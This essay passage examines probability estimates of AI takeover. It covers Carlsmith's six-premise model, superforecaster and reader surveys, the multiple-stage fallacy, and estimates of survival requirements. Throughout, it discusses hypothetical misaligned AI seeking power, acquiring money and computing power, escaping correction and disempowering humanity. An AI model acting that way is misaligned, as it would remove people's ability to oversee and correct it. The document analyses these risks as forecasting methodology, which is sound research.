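Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts, ran a second exercise with superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, paid for it. The forecasters read the report and filled in almost the same survey as the reviewers. They worked alone at first, then on a shared platform where they could challenge one another and revise their forecasts. Some additional superforecasters contributed their judgements on the platform. After a last round in May 2023, Good Judgment took the median of the final forecasts for each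 question.

| Premise | Carlsmith (2021) | Superforecasters' median (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment much harder | 40% | 58% |
| $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| First three multiplied | 21% | 42% |
| Last three multiplied | 25% | 0.5% |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |
| Stated total | 5% | 1% |

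The superforecasters gave the first three premises combined about twice the probability that Carlsmith did, and the last three about a fiftieth. Their medians for the first four premises imply about a 10% chance that misaligned AI does a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, close to Carlsmith's 13.5%. But Carlsmith thought such an unprecedented disaster was about eight times as likely to grow into a takeover as they did. Their medians for the first five premises therefore imply about a 0.5% chance of takeover, roughly a tenth of Carlsmith's.

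The 40% for the last premise reflects a different sort of disagreement. Carlsmith regards the premise as largely a philosophical question, on which he sees less reason to defer to forecasters. This figure does not affect the probability of takeover.

The stated total of 1% is about five times the product of the medians. This gap can arise without any arithmetic error, because the product of the medians can differ from the median of the forecasters' own totals. Suppose three forecasters judge two steps. The first says 90% and 10%, the second says 10% and 90%, and the third says 10% for both. The median for each step is 10%, and multiplying the medians gives 1%. But the forecasters' own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. The step medians match the third forecaster's answers and don't reflect the 90% that each of the other two gave to one step. The gap can also go the other way.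 If the third forecaster had said 90% for both steps, the medians would multiply to 81%, while the median total would still be 9%.

Good Judgment asked its forecasters a question that the earlier reviewers had not been asked. It described the multiple-stage fallacy and asked whether multiplying through the premises gave them a significantly higher or lower number than they would have given directly. The group's stated total was higher than the product of its premises, as someone who believes in the fallacy would predict. But the median effect could produce a fivefold gap even if every forecaster's total equalled their own product. Separating the two explanations requires comparing each person's total with their own product, as in the reviewers' table, where only Kokotajlo shows a large difference.

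The superforecasters also answered some questions that did not follow the six premises. They gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that someone builds AGI by 2070. This question differs in several ways from the one behind the 1% estimate, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show that the premises had hidden most of the risk. The 6% is conditional on AGI being built, while the 1% includes the chance that nobody builds the relevant systems. The 6% also covers another 130 years and includes any catastrophe from out-of-control AGI, whether or not the six premises describe it.

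We can remove one of these differences by multiplying the 6% by the superforecasters' 40% chance of AGI by 2070. This gives about a 2.4% chance that AGI arrives by then and leads to catastrophe by 2200, though the figure is rough because it multiplies two medians. It is still more than twice the 1%, but the later deadline could explain all of the difference. More oddly, the same group gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, compared with 40% for AGI. The definitions differ, and one can hold both views, but Carlsmith doubted that the difference in wording justified so large a gap.

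Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. The reviews' written arguments had not moved him much, and he was unsure how far to trust superforecasters on questions decades away, where their record is thinner. He had also expected many thoughtful people to be less worried than he was. But he accepted that he should become less confident because their estimates were lower, since higher ones would have made him more confident. That seems right, but the size of the change should depend on how surprised he was, and he thought afterwards that he would have expected the lower result.

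### Putting a range on each step

Carlsmith and his reviewers mostly gave one number per premise, although all of them were unsure of their numbers. *Dissolving AI Risk*, the essay for which Froolow made the 2022 search, claims that using single numbers makes people overestimate the risk almost tenfold. Froolow adapted the six premises to a slightly different question, the risk from out-of-control AGI once AGI exists, and surveyed 42 readers of Astral Codex Ten, LessWrong and the EA Forum, all sites where people discuss AI risk. Multiplying the average answer for each step gave a risk of 18.7%.

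Froolow then borrowed a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used in 2018 to estimate the chance that humans are alone in the universe. A computer picks one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another respondent's for the second, and so on, then multiplies the six answers. Froolow repeated this 5,000 times. About half of the estimates were below 3%, around 5% were 50% or more, and the headline average was 1.6%.

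The results are low because, when probabilities are multiplied, one very low answer shrinks the total by more than a high answer can offset. Six steps at 60% multiply to 4.7%. Changing one of them to 10% cuts the total by a factor of six, to 0.8%, while changing one to 100% raises it only to 7.8%. Ten of the 42 respondents gave at least one answer below 10%.

This is correct, and a good reason to look at the spread of an estimate as well as its middle. But it doesn't follow that the probability of catastrophe is 1.6%. Suppose a forecaster thinks a step's true probability is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, which averages 60%. If two such probabilities vary independently, their product has a 25% chance of being 4%, a 50% chance of being 20%, and a 25% chance of being 100%. The middle value is 20%, but the average is 36%, the same as 60% × 60%. When the probabilities vary independently, replacing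 each one with a range that has the same average doesn't change the average of the product. If the two are always high or low together, the product is equally likely to be 4% or 100%, and the average rises to 52%.

A person should bet using the ordinary mean of the estimates. Someone who tosses a coin to choose between a box with a 1% risk and a box with a 99% risk faces a 50% risk. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, which averages on a multiplicative scale and so gives very small estimates a lot of influence. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 estimates is 9.6%. Of these estimates, 7.6% put the risk above 35%, and these alone add at least 2.7 percentage points to the mean (0.076 × 0.35), which is more than the whole headline figure. Froolow replied that he weakly preferred the geometric mean and that the distribution mattered more than any single figure.

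The main objection to the method is that it picks each answer from a different person, which assumes that someone's view of one step is unrelated to their view of the next. One reader of the essay imagined two people, one who says 10% for all six steps and one who says 99% for all six. Their totals are about one in a million and 94%, so the average of the two is 47%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average drops to 2.6%, because nearly every chain includes some of the first person's 10% answers. The 2.6% describes a world in which each person was right about a random selection of steps, which is neither person's view nor a compromise between them.

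Mixing also gives outliers more influence. In the eleven complete or nearly complete rows of the reviewers' table, Thorstad's very low figures for alignment and disempowerment affect only his own total. If a computer picked each step's figure from a random row, at least one of those two figures would appear in about 17% of the results, nearly twice the share that one person in eleven should have.

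Froolow agreed that this was the essay's biggest weakness and calculated what happens when each respondent's answers stay together.

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed at random | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing the respondents' answers nearly halves the ordinary mean, so the answers were clearly not independent. The choice of average matters more, changing the result at least sixfold in either row. Keeping each respondent's answers together and taking the ordinary mean gives 17.3%, close to the 18.7% that the essay set out to correct. The geometric mean is also sensitive to extreme answers. It rose from 1.6% to about 7% when Froolow dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers for each step.

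Some readers objected to the premises, arguing that a catastrophe could happen in more ways than one chain of steps allows. Froolow answered that people who think so should publish their own model, which is a reasonable challenge but doesn't make the existing model more complete. Froolow also conceded that the model has a gap, because it treats AGI as something humans have to contain only once. If a later AGI could still try to take over after the first is contained, the model's structure is wrong however carefully people choose the numbers.

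The survey may be more useful than the 1.6%. The 14 respondents who described themselves as experts agreed fairly well with the others on every step except the one about AI scaling up to disempower humanity. The experts put the chance that people would fail to stop a misbehaving AI at about three in four, while the others put it at roughly one in two. That step accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals. Froolow calculated that better information about it would also do the most to separate the low estimates from the high ones.

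## Checking a step-by-step estimate for the multiple-stage fallacy

Kokotajlo and Soares both suspected that Carlsmith's method made the risk look smaller than it is by splitting it into premises. This error is called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into stages, judges the probability of each stage poorly, and multiplies them to get a total that is too low. Anyone can make this charge against an estimate with more than a few steps, so it is useful only if the critic identifies the mistake and gives some idea of its size.

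### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to become the Republican presidential candidate. The last two were collecting enough delegates and winning the party convention. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, and multiplying these gives 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. Silver published an estimate of 2%, and Trump went on to win the nomination.

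By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Two more at 50% each would have given him a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from that month, Yudkowsky used this gap to attack the whole style of reasoning. He argued that people fail to update on the success of earlier stages, overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, and avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely. He said he had never used the method and advised others not to.

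One failed forecast is weak evidence against a method. Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, and Yudkowsky chose this example after the forecast had started to go wrong. Silver's team also had no statistical model, because the current nomination process dates only from 1972 and the data are patchy. Morris (2016) reports in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* that Silver later explained they had turned "subjective odds" into percentages.

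*Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang 2016) mentions that Silver also came to think he should have started from a probability of 10–12%. Six equal stages multiply to 11% if each has a chance of about 69%. The forecast Silver regretted gave each stage 50%, which is 19 percentage points lower, and I doubt that many people can tell by introspection which of the two they believe.

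### Failing to update on the earlier steps

The chain rule uses the probability of each step given that the earlier steps have succeeded. Suppose the jelly beans in a jar are equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue. The chance of drawing 100 blue beans is one third, because if the first bean is blue, they all are. Treating the draws as independent would give (1/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

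Early successes are usually weaker evidence than that. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the jar holds a single colour and a 50% chance that it is a very large jar with an even mixture of all three. The first bean has a 33% chance of being blue. Each blue bean raises the chance that the next one is blue, to 67% for the second, 83% for the third and 93% for the fourth. The chance of four blue beans in a row is therefore 17%, compared with 1.2% if each bean had an independent one-in-three chance.

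Yudkowsky suspects that Silver made this mistake. When Silver judged the delegate stage, he was probably picturing the weak candidate he believed Trump to be in 2015, not one who had already won everything up to March. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith says that if the real question was whether Trump was a very effective campaigner, the forecast should have addressed that directly.

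Suppose a forecaster had put a 20% chance on Trump being a very effective campaigner, and gave him a 90% chance of passing each stage if he was and 40% if he wasn't. Trump's chance of passing any single stage, judged alone, is then 50%, as Silver said. But his chance of passing all six is 0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶, or about 11%. After four successes, the forecaster would be 86% sure that Trump was effective and would give him a 72% chance of passing the last two. Such figures are easy to pick after the event, but they show that one hidden factor is enough to reconcile Silver's 50% per stage with his later 10–12% and with the market's 74%.

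Sometimes an early success also makes the next one easier. *Did data journalism lose*, an earlier post on Wang's election site, notes that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's rules to favour him. An AI that had acquired money and computing power would have a similar advantage at its next step.

People who know the rule may still not follow it. Yudkowsky thinks they revise their estimates much less when they imagine four surprising successes than when they see them happen. The worst example he gave of the fallacy was *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities* (2011), in which the blogger Jeff Kaufman estimated the chance that a company could freeze him after his death and people could later revive him, probably as a computer program.

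Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he had conditioned every figure on the earlier problems not happening, and had said so in a footnote. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He also thought it fairly unlikely that running him as a simulation would cost too much, since a world that had got that far would probably have very cheap computers. But he agreed that it is really hard to think like someone who has watched A, B and C happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

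A commenter on Yudkowsky's post described a link between steps that Kaufman might have missed. Kaufman's figures gave about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there was probably a reason, such as cryonics becoming a large and successful industry, and somebody would then be more likely to develop the technology for revival. Kaufman had about 30 probabilities, and nobody can work through every such explanation for each of them.

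When an estimate has only five or six steps, it is practical to check each one. The estimator can write down the most likely reason all the earlier steps succeeded, then judge the step assuming that reason holds. If none of the figures change, either the steps are independent or the estimator has not updated. Some figures may go down. For example, a trillion dollars of damage caused by AI systems would be evidence that they are dangerous and hard to control, but it would also make people more cautious.

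Carlsmith did condition his figures to some extent. The three-premise version in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* leaves out the premise about strong incentives, and there he put the alignment premise at 35% instead of 40%, because without strong incentives fewer unsafe systems would look attractive enough to deploy. That change is in the right direction, but Soares doubted that Carlsmith's adjustments were large enough, and said he saw no sign of the skill needed to push conditional probabilities far enough towards the extremes.

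### Missing other ways to reach the outcome

Multiplying the steps gives the probability that the outcome happens with every listed step in place. If it could also happen without one of them, the total is higher:

P(takeover) = P(takeover with all the steps) / P(all the steps given takeover)

The denominator is the share of the total takeover probability that comes from cases where every premise is true. Carlsmith's first five premises multiply to 5.4%. If that share is four-fifths, the total probability of takeover is 6.8%, and if it is half, the total is 10.8%. Missing routes can therefore double his estimate only if they account for at least half of the total.

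Carlsmith does not think anything close to half of the risk comes from scenarios in which one of his premises is false. Almost any story of catastrophe by AI power-seeking includes a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity, and the main stories all involve strong incentives and a hard alignment problem. He thinks the likeliest exceptions are cases where the incentives are weaker than he assumed, or where alignment is easy but people still fail at it.

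He seems right about sudden takeovers. A slow loss of control is a bigger gap, because it could happen even if the third and fourth premises were false. If someone gives that process a 10% chance of ending in AI control, and counts the result as a takeover, their probability for this route alone is higher than the one Carlsmith gets by multiplying all his premises.

Kaufman looked for other routes before he settled on a single chain. A company might revive his body without scanning his brain, but the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are so toxic that he put this below 0.1%. He thought the other suggestions he had seen, such as copies of him in other universes, were even less likely. Yudkowsky accepts that overlooked routes played no critical role in Silver's forecast. Overlooking routes is the easiest of the three errors to check for, because the estimator can assume that a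 takeover has happened and ask in what share of such histories each premise came true.

### Avoiding extreme probabilities

When people feel unsure about a step, they tend to give it a probability near 50%. Soares points out that someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three.

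| Chance given to each step | 3 steps | 6 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% | about 1 in 17 million |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 29% |
| Needed for a total of 90% | 96.5% | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The last column shows that the problem remains even when the estimator is fairly confident in each step. Suppose an event has a true probability of 90% and a critic divides it into 24 steps. Someone who gives each step 95% will conclude that the event has a 29% chance. To reach 90%, they would have to give each step 99.6%. Most people have no feeling for the difference between 95% and 99.6%, which is the difference between expecting a failure once in 20 tries and about once in 230.

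Silver's last two stages are a milder case. Trump needed something like a 90% chance of collecting the delegates and then an 80% chance of winning the convention for the market's 74% to be right. Yudkowsky says those figures would have sounded overconfident without the market, and he thinks people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially likely to avoid giving them. One commenter objected that overconfidence is the much more common mistake. Another replied that the two points are compatible, because too little confidence about each stage produces far too much confidence that the event won't happen.

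Soares worries that this mostly produced Carlsmith's 5%, since 5% lies between 1.6% and 12.5% and is close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. That isn't much evidence, because many honest estimates would also fall in that range. The near match between Carlsmith's six-premise and three-premise totals is weak evidence against the charge, since he tried to make them agree. But his average probability per premise fell from about 61% in the six-premise version to 36% in the three-premise version, so he was clearly not choosing 50% each time.

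Soares ran the same comparison on himself. His probabilities for his own three premises multiply to 77%, and he guessed that Carlsmith's six premises would give him a lower number, even though he was on guard against the effect. His quick estimates for the six, to the nearest 5%, were 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%.

The best protection is to merge neighbouring steps and judge them again as one. If the new figure differs from the product of the old ones, at least one of the figures is wrong. Kaufman gives the example of someone who puts 50% on a war, 50% on a war with Russia and 50% on a war with China. These can't all be right unless the two wars would always happen together. He had found a similar problem in the first version of his cryonics list, which had so many "other" categories that he was giving a 75% chance of failure to causes he couldn't name. He later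 removed most of that 75% and dropped the steps that were very likely to succeed.

Yudkowsky adds that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages. Kaufman answered that he had wanted cryonics to work, and that he had fixed the probability at which he would sign up before building the model. It also helps to settle the list of steps before putting a number on any of them, so that the estimator can't add a step because the total looks too high.

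### Whether correlated judgements matter more than missing routes

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues with a stated confidence of 75% that multiplying the stages' probabilities gives systematically low answers, but that the missing routes people blame explain little of this, at least for Carlsmith's premises. It attributes more of the error to estimators underestimating how strongly the stages depend on one another.

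The post describes two ways this happens. The same rule of thumb can lie behind several answers. For example, someone who expects progress to be gradual will doubt both that alignment is hard and that a disaster could grow into a takeover. If alignment turns out to be hard, the rule of thumb has become less reliable, so the second doubt should weaken too. People rarely make this second correction, because they change their mind about the one premise and keep the rule.

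The other way depends on who proposed the list. Usually someone estimates the risk of AI takeover because other people think it is high. If the first three premises come true against the estimator's expectations, that is evidence that the people who predicted them are reliable, and those people predicted the remaining premises too. The post compares this to a trader who bets against the market on a different company each day and loses on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. On Thursday the trader should hesitate, even if the reasoning behind the new bet is separate. This lesson is hard to apply to one's own probabilities, because a trader who has lost three bets still doesn't know what other traders know.

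As evidence, the post correlates the figures that Carlsmith's reviewers gave to different premises and finds mostly positive correlations. The author suggests that an expectation of sudden change could explain the correlation between alignment and disempowerment in particular. In the reviewers' table in the previous section, the correlation between those two columns is about 0.9 in log odds, leaving out Soares, who did not use the six premises. Also leaving out Thorstad, whose figures are very low, reduces it to about 0.7, with only nine people remaining.

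The author says readers should put almost no trust in this evidence, and that is fair. The correlations are not independent, so counting how many are positive overstates the case. The author also spread Soares's combined figures over several premises, which made Soares's answers uniformly high. More importantly, a correlation across reviewers doesn't show that any of them failed to condition. The same pattern would appear if every reviewer had conditioned perfectly but some were generally more worried than others.

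The post also appeals to a theorem about idealised reasoners. If a simple process keeps producing statements that turn out to be true, such a reasoner's confidence in the next one approaches certainty as the list grows. This result holds in the limit, and Carlsmith's list has only six statements.

But the argument does not depend on the correlations or the theorem. People plausibly update too little on successes they only imagine, and the Trump calculation shows how much that can matter. There is no measurement of how much too little forecasters typically update, so nobody can correct an estimate by a standard factor.

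### Psychologists found the opposite error

People also overrate conjunctions, an error psychologists have studied for much longer. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel let people choose between bets. Most people preferred a bet on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting the marble back each time, to a bet on drawing red once from a bag that was half red. The run of seven has a chance of only 0.9⁷, or 48%. Most also preferred the single 50% draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red, although that bet has a 52% chance of winning.

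Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman explained these choices in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). People start from the chance of a single draw and adjust too little for the number of draws. They therefore overestimate the chance of success for plans that need many things to go right, and underestimate the risk in systems that fail if any one part fails. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman reported that professional forecasters made a related error. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year. Another group gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland together with a suspension of relations. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

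This is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument, because Bar-Hillel's bettors judged the whole run at once instead of multiplying. Multiplying would have given them the right answer, since they knew the chance at each draw and the draws were independent. Someone estimating the risk of takeover doesn't know the chance of each step or whether the steps are independent. So a person may well overrate a takeover story when hearing it told and underrate the risk of takeover when multiplying its steps. If the two methods give different numbers, the true probability could lie between them, but it may not.

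Research on how people judge lists of possibilities is more relevant to the objection to multiplying. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. When the diagram left out several major causes, people should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" about sixfold, but they only about doubled it. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Koehler found that describing a possibility in more detail makes it seem more likely. People who separately judged the share of deaths due to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes gave answers that added up to 73%, while those who judged natural causes as a whole said 58%.

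A list of steps in a takeover is also a list of places where it could fail. If people give more weight to whatever a list spells out, a six-step list should make failure seem more likely than a single question about the overall risk would, so multiplying the step estimates should give a lower probability of takeover. A list of routes should have the opposite effect. This is an extrapolation, because neither study asked people to multiply conditional probabilities.

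Splitting a question into parts seems to improve the answer for some questions but not others. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon, in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments* (1975), asked people to estimate quantities such as the amount of Polaroid film used in the United States in a year. Those who estimated the parts and combined them did better, especially on subjects they knew little about. But Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, in *Divide and Conquer?* (1993), found no gain when people gave probability distributions for uncertain quantities. Neither result is much evidence about long chains of conditional probabilities for an event that has never happened.

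### The case for multiplying anyway

The chain rule is a theorem, so if the conditional probabilities are right and every step is necessary, the product is right however many steps there are. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post disliked the name because calling the method a fallacy lets a critic dismiss an estimate without finding anything wrong with it. One quoted a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, who recalled that the top forecasters used the method all the time and did not consider it inaccurate. This is only an anecdote, but the study scored those people's forecasts.

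Kaufman's example is the conversion funnel, in which a company predicts how many people will buy something by estimating the share who get through each step and multiplying. He says that such estimates aren't perfect but do much better than guessing the final rate directly. He also rightly points out that Yudkowsky had offered two examples of failure, Silver's forecast and Kaufman's own post, and that judging the method would take many more. The funnel is a weaker argument here, because companies can watch thousands of customers at each step and correct their estimates, whereas forecasters of AI takeover have no cases to count.

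A long list of steps does not lead everyone to a tiny estimate. People who assigned their own probabilities to the obstacles to cryonics got odds of success ranging from 1:4 to 1:435.

Carlsmith's report discusses the problem just before giving its probabilities. It names nearly the same three biases as Yudkowsky, but adds that using very few premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to go right. A bias in one method does not show that another method is better. Besides the three-premise version, the appendix restates the argument in positive terms, as a series of ways people could avoid the catastrophe, and arrives at about a 95% chance of avoiding it. Carlsmith doubted that these exercises removed much bias. He also thought it might be worth splitting the argument into many more premises to show conjunctions hidden within the six, the opposite of what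 his critics wanted.

In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith also argues that claims differ in how conjunctive they are. For example, anyone judging the prediction that you will win the lottery and then, next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you should split it into parts and multiply their probabilities. The skill is to find the divisions a claim actually has without adding others. He thinks three parts is close to the minimum for AI risk, because the argument needs powerful AI to arrive, alignment to be a real problem, and people to fail to solve it. Reasonable people can be unsure about each for largely separate reasons.

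This seems right to me, and it limits the force of the objection that the steps have hidden dependence. As Carlsmith says, how hard alignment is in itself has little to do with when AI arrives or how well governments respond. The main link between them would be a fact about the forecasters, such as Yudkowsky turning out to be right about AI in general. Carlsmith also suggests two other possible links, a very rapid rise in AI capabilities and general incompetence in how society responds. An estimator can write down such factors and make separate estimates with and without them, as in the Trump example. Soares agreed that some arguments really are conjunctive, but he still objected that the argument for survival is one of them, which calls for a separate estimate of survival.

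### A five-stage estimate under attack

A dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shows what the three checks can and can't settle. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed the book and gave five ways in which things could go well, each on the assumption that the ones before it had not worked out:

- nobody ever builds AI that could seize power (10%);
- ordinary training makes such systems safe enough (70%);
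- more sophisticated alignment methods succeed (70%);
- people catch dangerous systems in a near miss and shut them down (60%);
- the AI is unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chance that all five fail is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. Once Trump had passed three stages, he was very likely to pass the rest, but a misaligned AI that had given no warning would still be far from certain to kill everyone.

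Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the estimate contains all three errors, and that telling yourself you are conditioning on the earlier stages doesn't mean you have done it. He objected in particular to the blogger's reliance at each step on "the outside view", a general sense of how uncertain such things are. By the later stages, the estimator should be imagining a quite specific world, where general caution is a poor guide. He also listed routes that the five stages leave out, including deliberate misuse, gradual disempowerment and a single power-hungry system among many safe ones.

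The objection about updating is the strongest. The second and third items both get 70%, as if the failure of ordinary training were no evidence of how hard alignment is. The two 30% chances of failure multiply to 9%, which gives researchers a 91% chance of making such AI safe by one method or the other if someone builds it. Anyone who would not have said 91% when asked directly should change at least one of the figures. The same failures would also suggest that developers are careless, and so less likely to react well to a near miss. If the chance of failure at the third and fourth stages is 60% each, instead of 30% and 40%, the total rises from 2.6% to 7.8%.

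The other two charges are less convincing. The blogger counted misuse separately, at 8%, and it falls outside the definition of takeover if humans end up in control, but the slow loss of control is a real omission, for the same reason as in Carlsmith's list. The five chances of failure range from 30% to 90%, so the blogger doesn't seem to drift to the middle whenever a question is hard. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, and his deeper disagreement with the blogger is about the second item. He thinks that no existing AI system is aligned, and that today's systems seem friendly mostly because they are too weak to do real harm. If he is right, the 70% for ordinary training is far too high, and would be just as wrong in a one-step estimate.

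## Estimating survival as well and reconciling the two numbers

Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways things could go well and treated any one of them as enough. Soares thinks this is backwards. In his view, humanity survives only if many things all go right, so anyone who estimates the chance of takeover by multiplying the probabilities of its steps should also estimate the chance of survival by multiplying the probabilities of its requirements. If both estimates are sound and concern the same outcome, they add up to 100%.

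### What has to go right

Soares posts on forums under a username. So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, puts the chance that misaligned AI ruins humanity within our lifetimes at more than 90%. He wrote the post because people kept telling him they couldn't see how he was so sure that humanity would hit such a narrow target as catastrophe. He thinks survival is the narrow target. His list has about fifteen requirements in three groups:

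- There must be some way of using an early AGI that would stop later systems from destroying the world. A leading organisation must know of it, accept it and have time to build and align its system, which probably means a lead of several years or unusually cautious rivals. Governments must not get in the way.
- People working on alignment must have a central part in building the system. They must see every lethal problem early enough to solve it, often without an AGI to study, and their work must be productive and build on itself.
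- The first team to have AGI must care about alignment in the right way, notice warning signs and tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure. It must also avoid splitting up or leaking what it knows.

If fifteen requirements were independent and each had an 80% chance of holding, the chance that all of them held would be only 3.5%. Soares doesn't multiply probabilities, and his conclusion doesn't depend on having so many requirements. If each of the three groups has a 46% chance of holding, given that the earlier groups hold, the chance of survival is about 10%.

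Soares calls the list a toy model and concedes that some requirements trade off against each other. A very good technical solution, for example, might make up for a badly run team. Humanity might also avoid the problem altogether, perhaps by learning to copy human brains into computers before anyone builds AGI. That possibility sets a minimum for the chance of survival, though he thinks the minimum is low.

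In a comment on Soares's post, titotal pointed out a larger gap in the argument, which assumes without stating it as a premise that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity. Bensinger replied with his reasons for expecting AI to far outperform human scientists. These support giving the premise a high probability, but they don't justify leaving it out. If the requirements have a 10% chance of all holding, and humanity has a 20% chance of defeating or outlasting the AI if they don't all hold, the chance of survival rises from 10% to 28%.

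### Incompetence as the shared cause

Soares expected readers to accuse him of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, since he had warned others against multiplying the chances of correlated events. He agrees that the requirements are correlated. Meeting one would be evidence that humanity can meet the others, so survival is more likely than the product of their chances. He adds that his estimate of survival could not fall below the chance that he is wrong about human competence, however many requirements he included.

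But he thinks the correlation mostly works against survival, because incompetence is a shared cause of failure to meet the requirements. His main example is the American government's response to Covid. By his account, the government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and told citizens not to use such equipment. He also says that most alignment research doesn't try to engage with the problems he considers lethal.

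A small model shows how much depends on this judgement. Suppose there is a 10% chance that humanity turns out to be competent about AGI. Each of the three groups of requirements then has a 90% chance if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance of survival is

0.1 × 0.9³ + 0.9 × 0.2³ ≈ 8%.

Each group has a 27% chance overall, so an estimator who treated them as independent would put the chance of survival at 2%. Allowing for the correlation quadruples that chance, but the probability of ruin is still above 90%, as Soares says. If the chance of competence is 50% instead of 10%, the chance of survival rises to 37%. In this model, nearly all of the chance of survival comes from the competent case, and the probability of competence matters much more than the length of the list.

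That makes the evidence for incompetence look weak. A pandemic is only one case, and societies have responded very differently to different dangers. Cappelen and colleagues note that the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, while nobody has banned cars, which kill over a million people a year. Someone who agrees with every item on Soares's list could reasonably put competence at 30% and conclude that humanity has about a one in four chance of surviving.

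### Cautious answers favour different sides

Carlsmith tried to check his estimate by restating it as a series of ways to avoid catastrophe, which gave about a 95% chance of avoiding it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares answers that this is no reassurance, because only one part of the restated argument needs to hold. If each of n parts is given a 50% chance, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 7/8 for three parts and 63/64, or about 98%, for six. Carlsmith replied that he meant the restatement to address a different bias, the feeling that it is more virtuous to be sceptical and so to give any claim a low probability.

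The same arithmetic applies when survival has the requirements. The table gives the probability of takeover for an estimator who answers 50% to everything.

| Items on the list | All are steps that a takeover needs | All are requirements for survival |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 0.003% | 99.997% |

The last column shows the most extreme form of the reverse multiple-stage fallacy, in which each failed requirement counts as a separate route to disaster. The same error can occur with small probabilities. Suppose there are ten independent routes to takeover, each with a 2% chance, for a total of about 18%. Someone who slightly overestimates each route, at 5%, will get about 40%. People seldom do this calculation openly. More often they say that the case for disaster is disjunctive and let the listener assume the probability is high.

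Less extreme caution has a similar effect. Someone who never gives any requirement more than a 90% chance will put survival at 21% or less if it depends on fifteen requirements, and the same limit would apply to any other subject.

### Problems that need solving at the first attempt

A fictional dialogue on LessWrong applies the charge of the multiple-stage fallacy to a common argument for doom. Doomimir, the pessimist, argues that developing AI gradually doesn't remove the danger of a "first critical try". People can correct AI systems that are weaker than they are, but at some point the systems become too strong to correct, and the training has to keep working anyway. If two dozen things change between the two periods and developers prepare for three-quarters of them, some of their solutions will still fail, and they will have no solution for the remaining quarter of the changes.

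Simplicia, the optimist, asks why two dozen is the right number of parts, since enough parts can make even a likely outcome look doubtful. She compares the argument to a proof that nobody could build a program that makes pictures people enjoy, because nobody could solve the separate problems of getting hands, birds and composition right all at the first attempt. Such programs exist, and those problems weren't separate. Doomimir calls her question stupid and doesn't answer it.

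One commenter replied on his behalf that nobody solved image generation at the first attempt. The early programs were very bad, and people improved them step by step because a bad picture does no harm. This is a good reply to the analogy, but it doesn't make the 24 changes independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that training generalises well. If it does, AI systems handle each change safely 99.5% of the time, and if it doesn't, they do so 90% of the time. Each change on its own then has about a 95% chance of going well. The chance that all 24 go well is 48%, compared with 27% if they were independent.

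Another commenter suggested evidence that could settle which case is real. If a team repeatedly fixes problems only after discovering them, it probably won't foresee the next one. If it has a record of preventing minor problems, or if none arise, there is more reason to hope that it will also avoid a lethal one.

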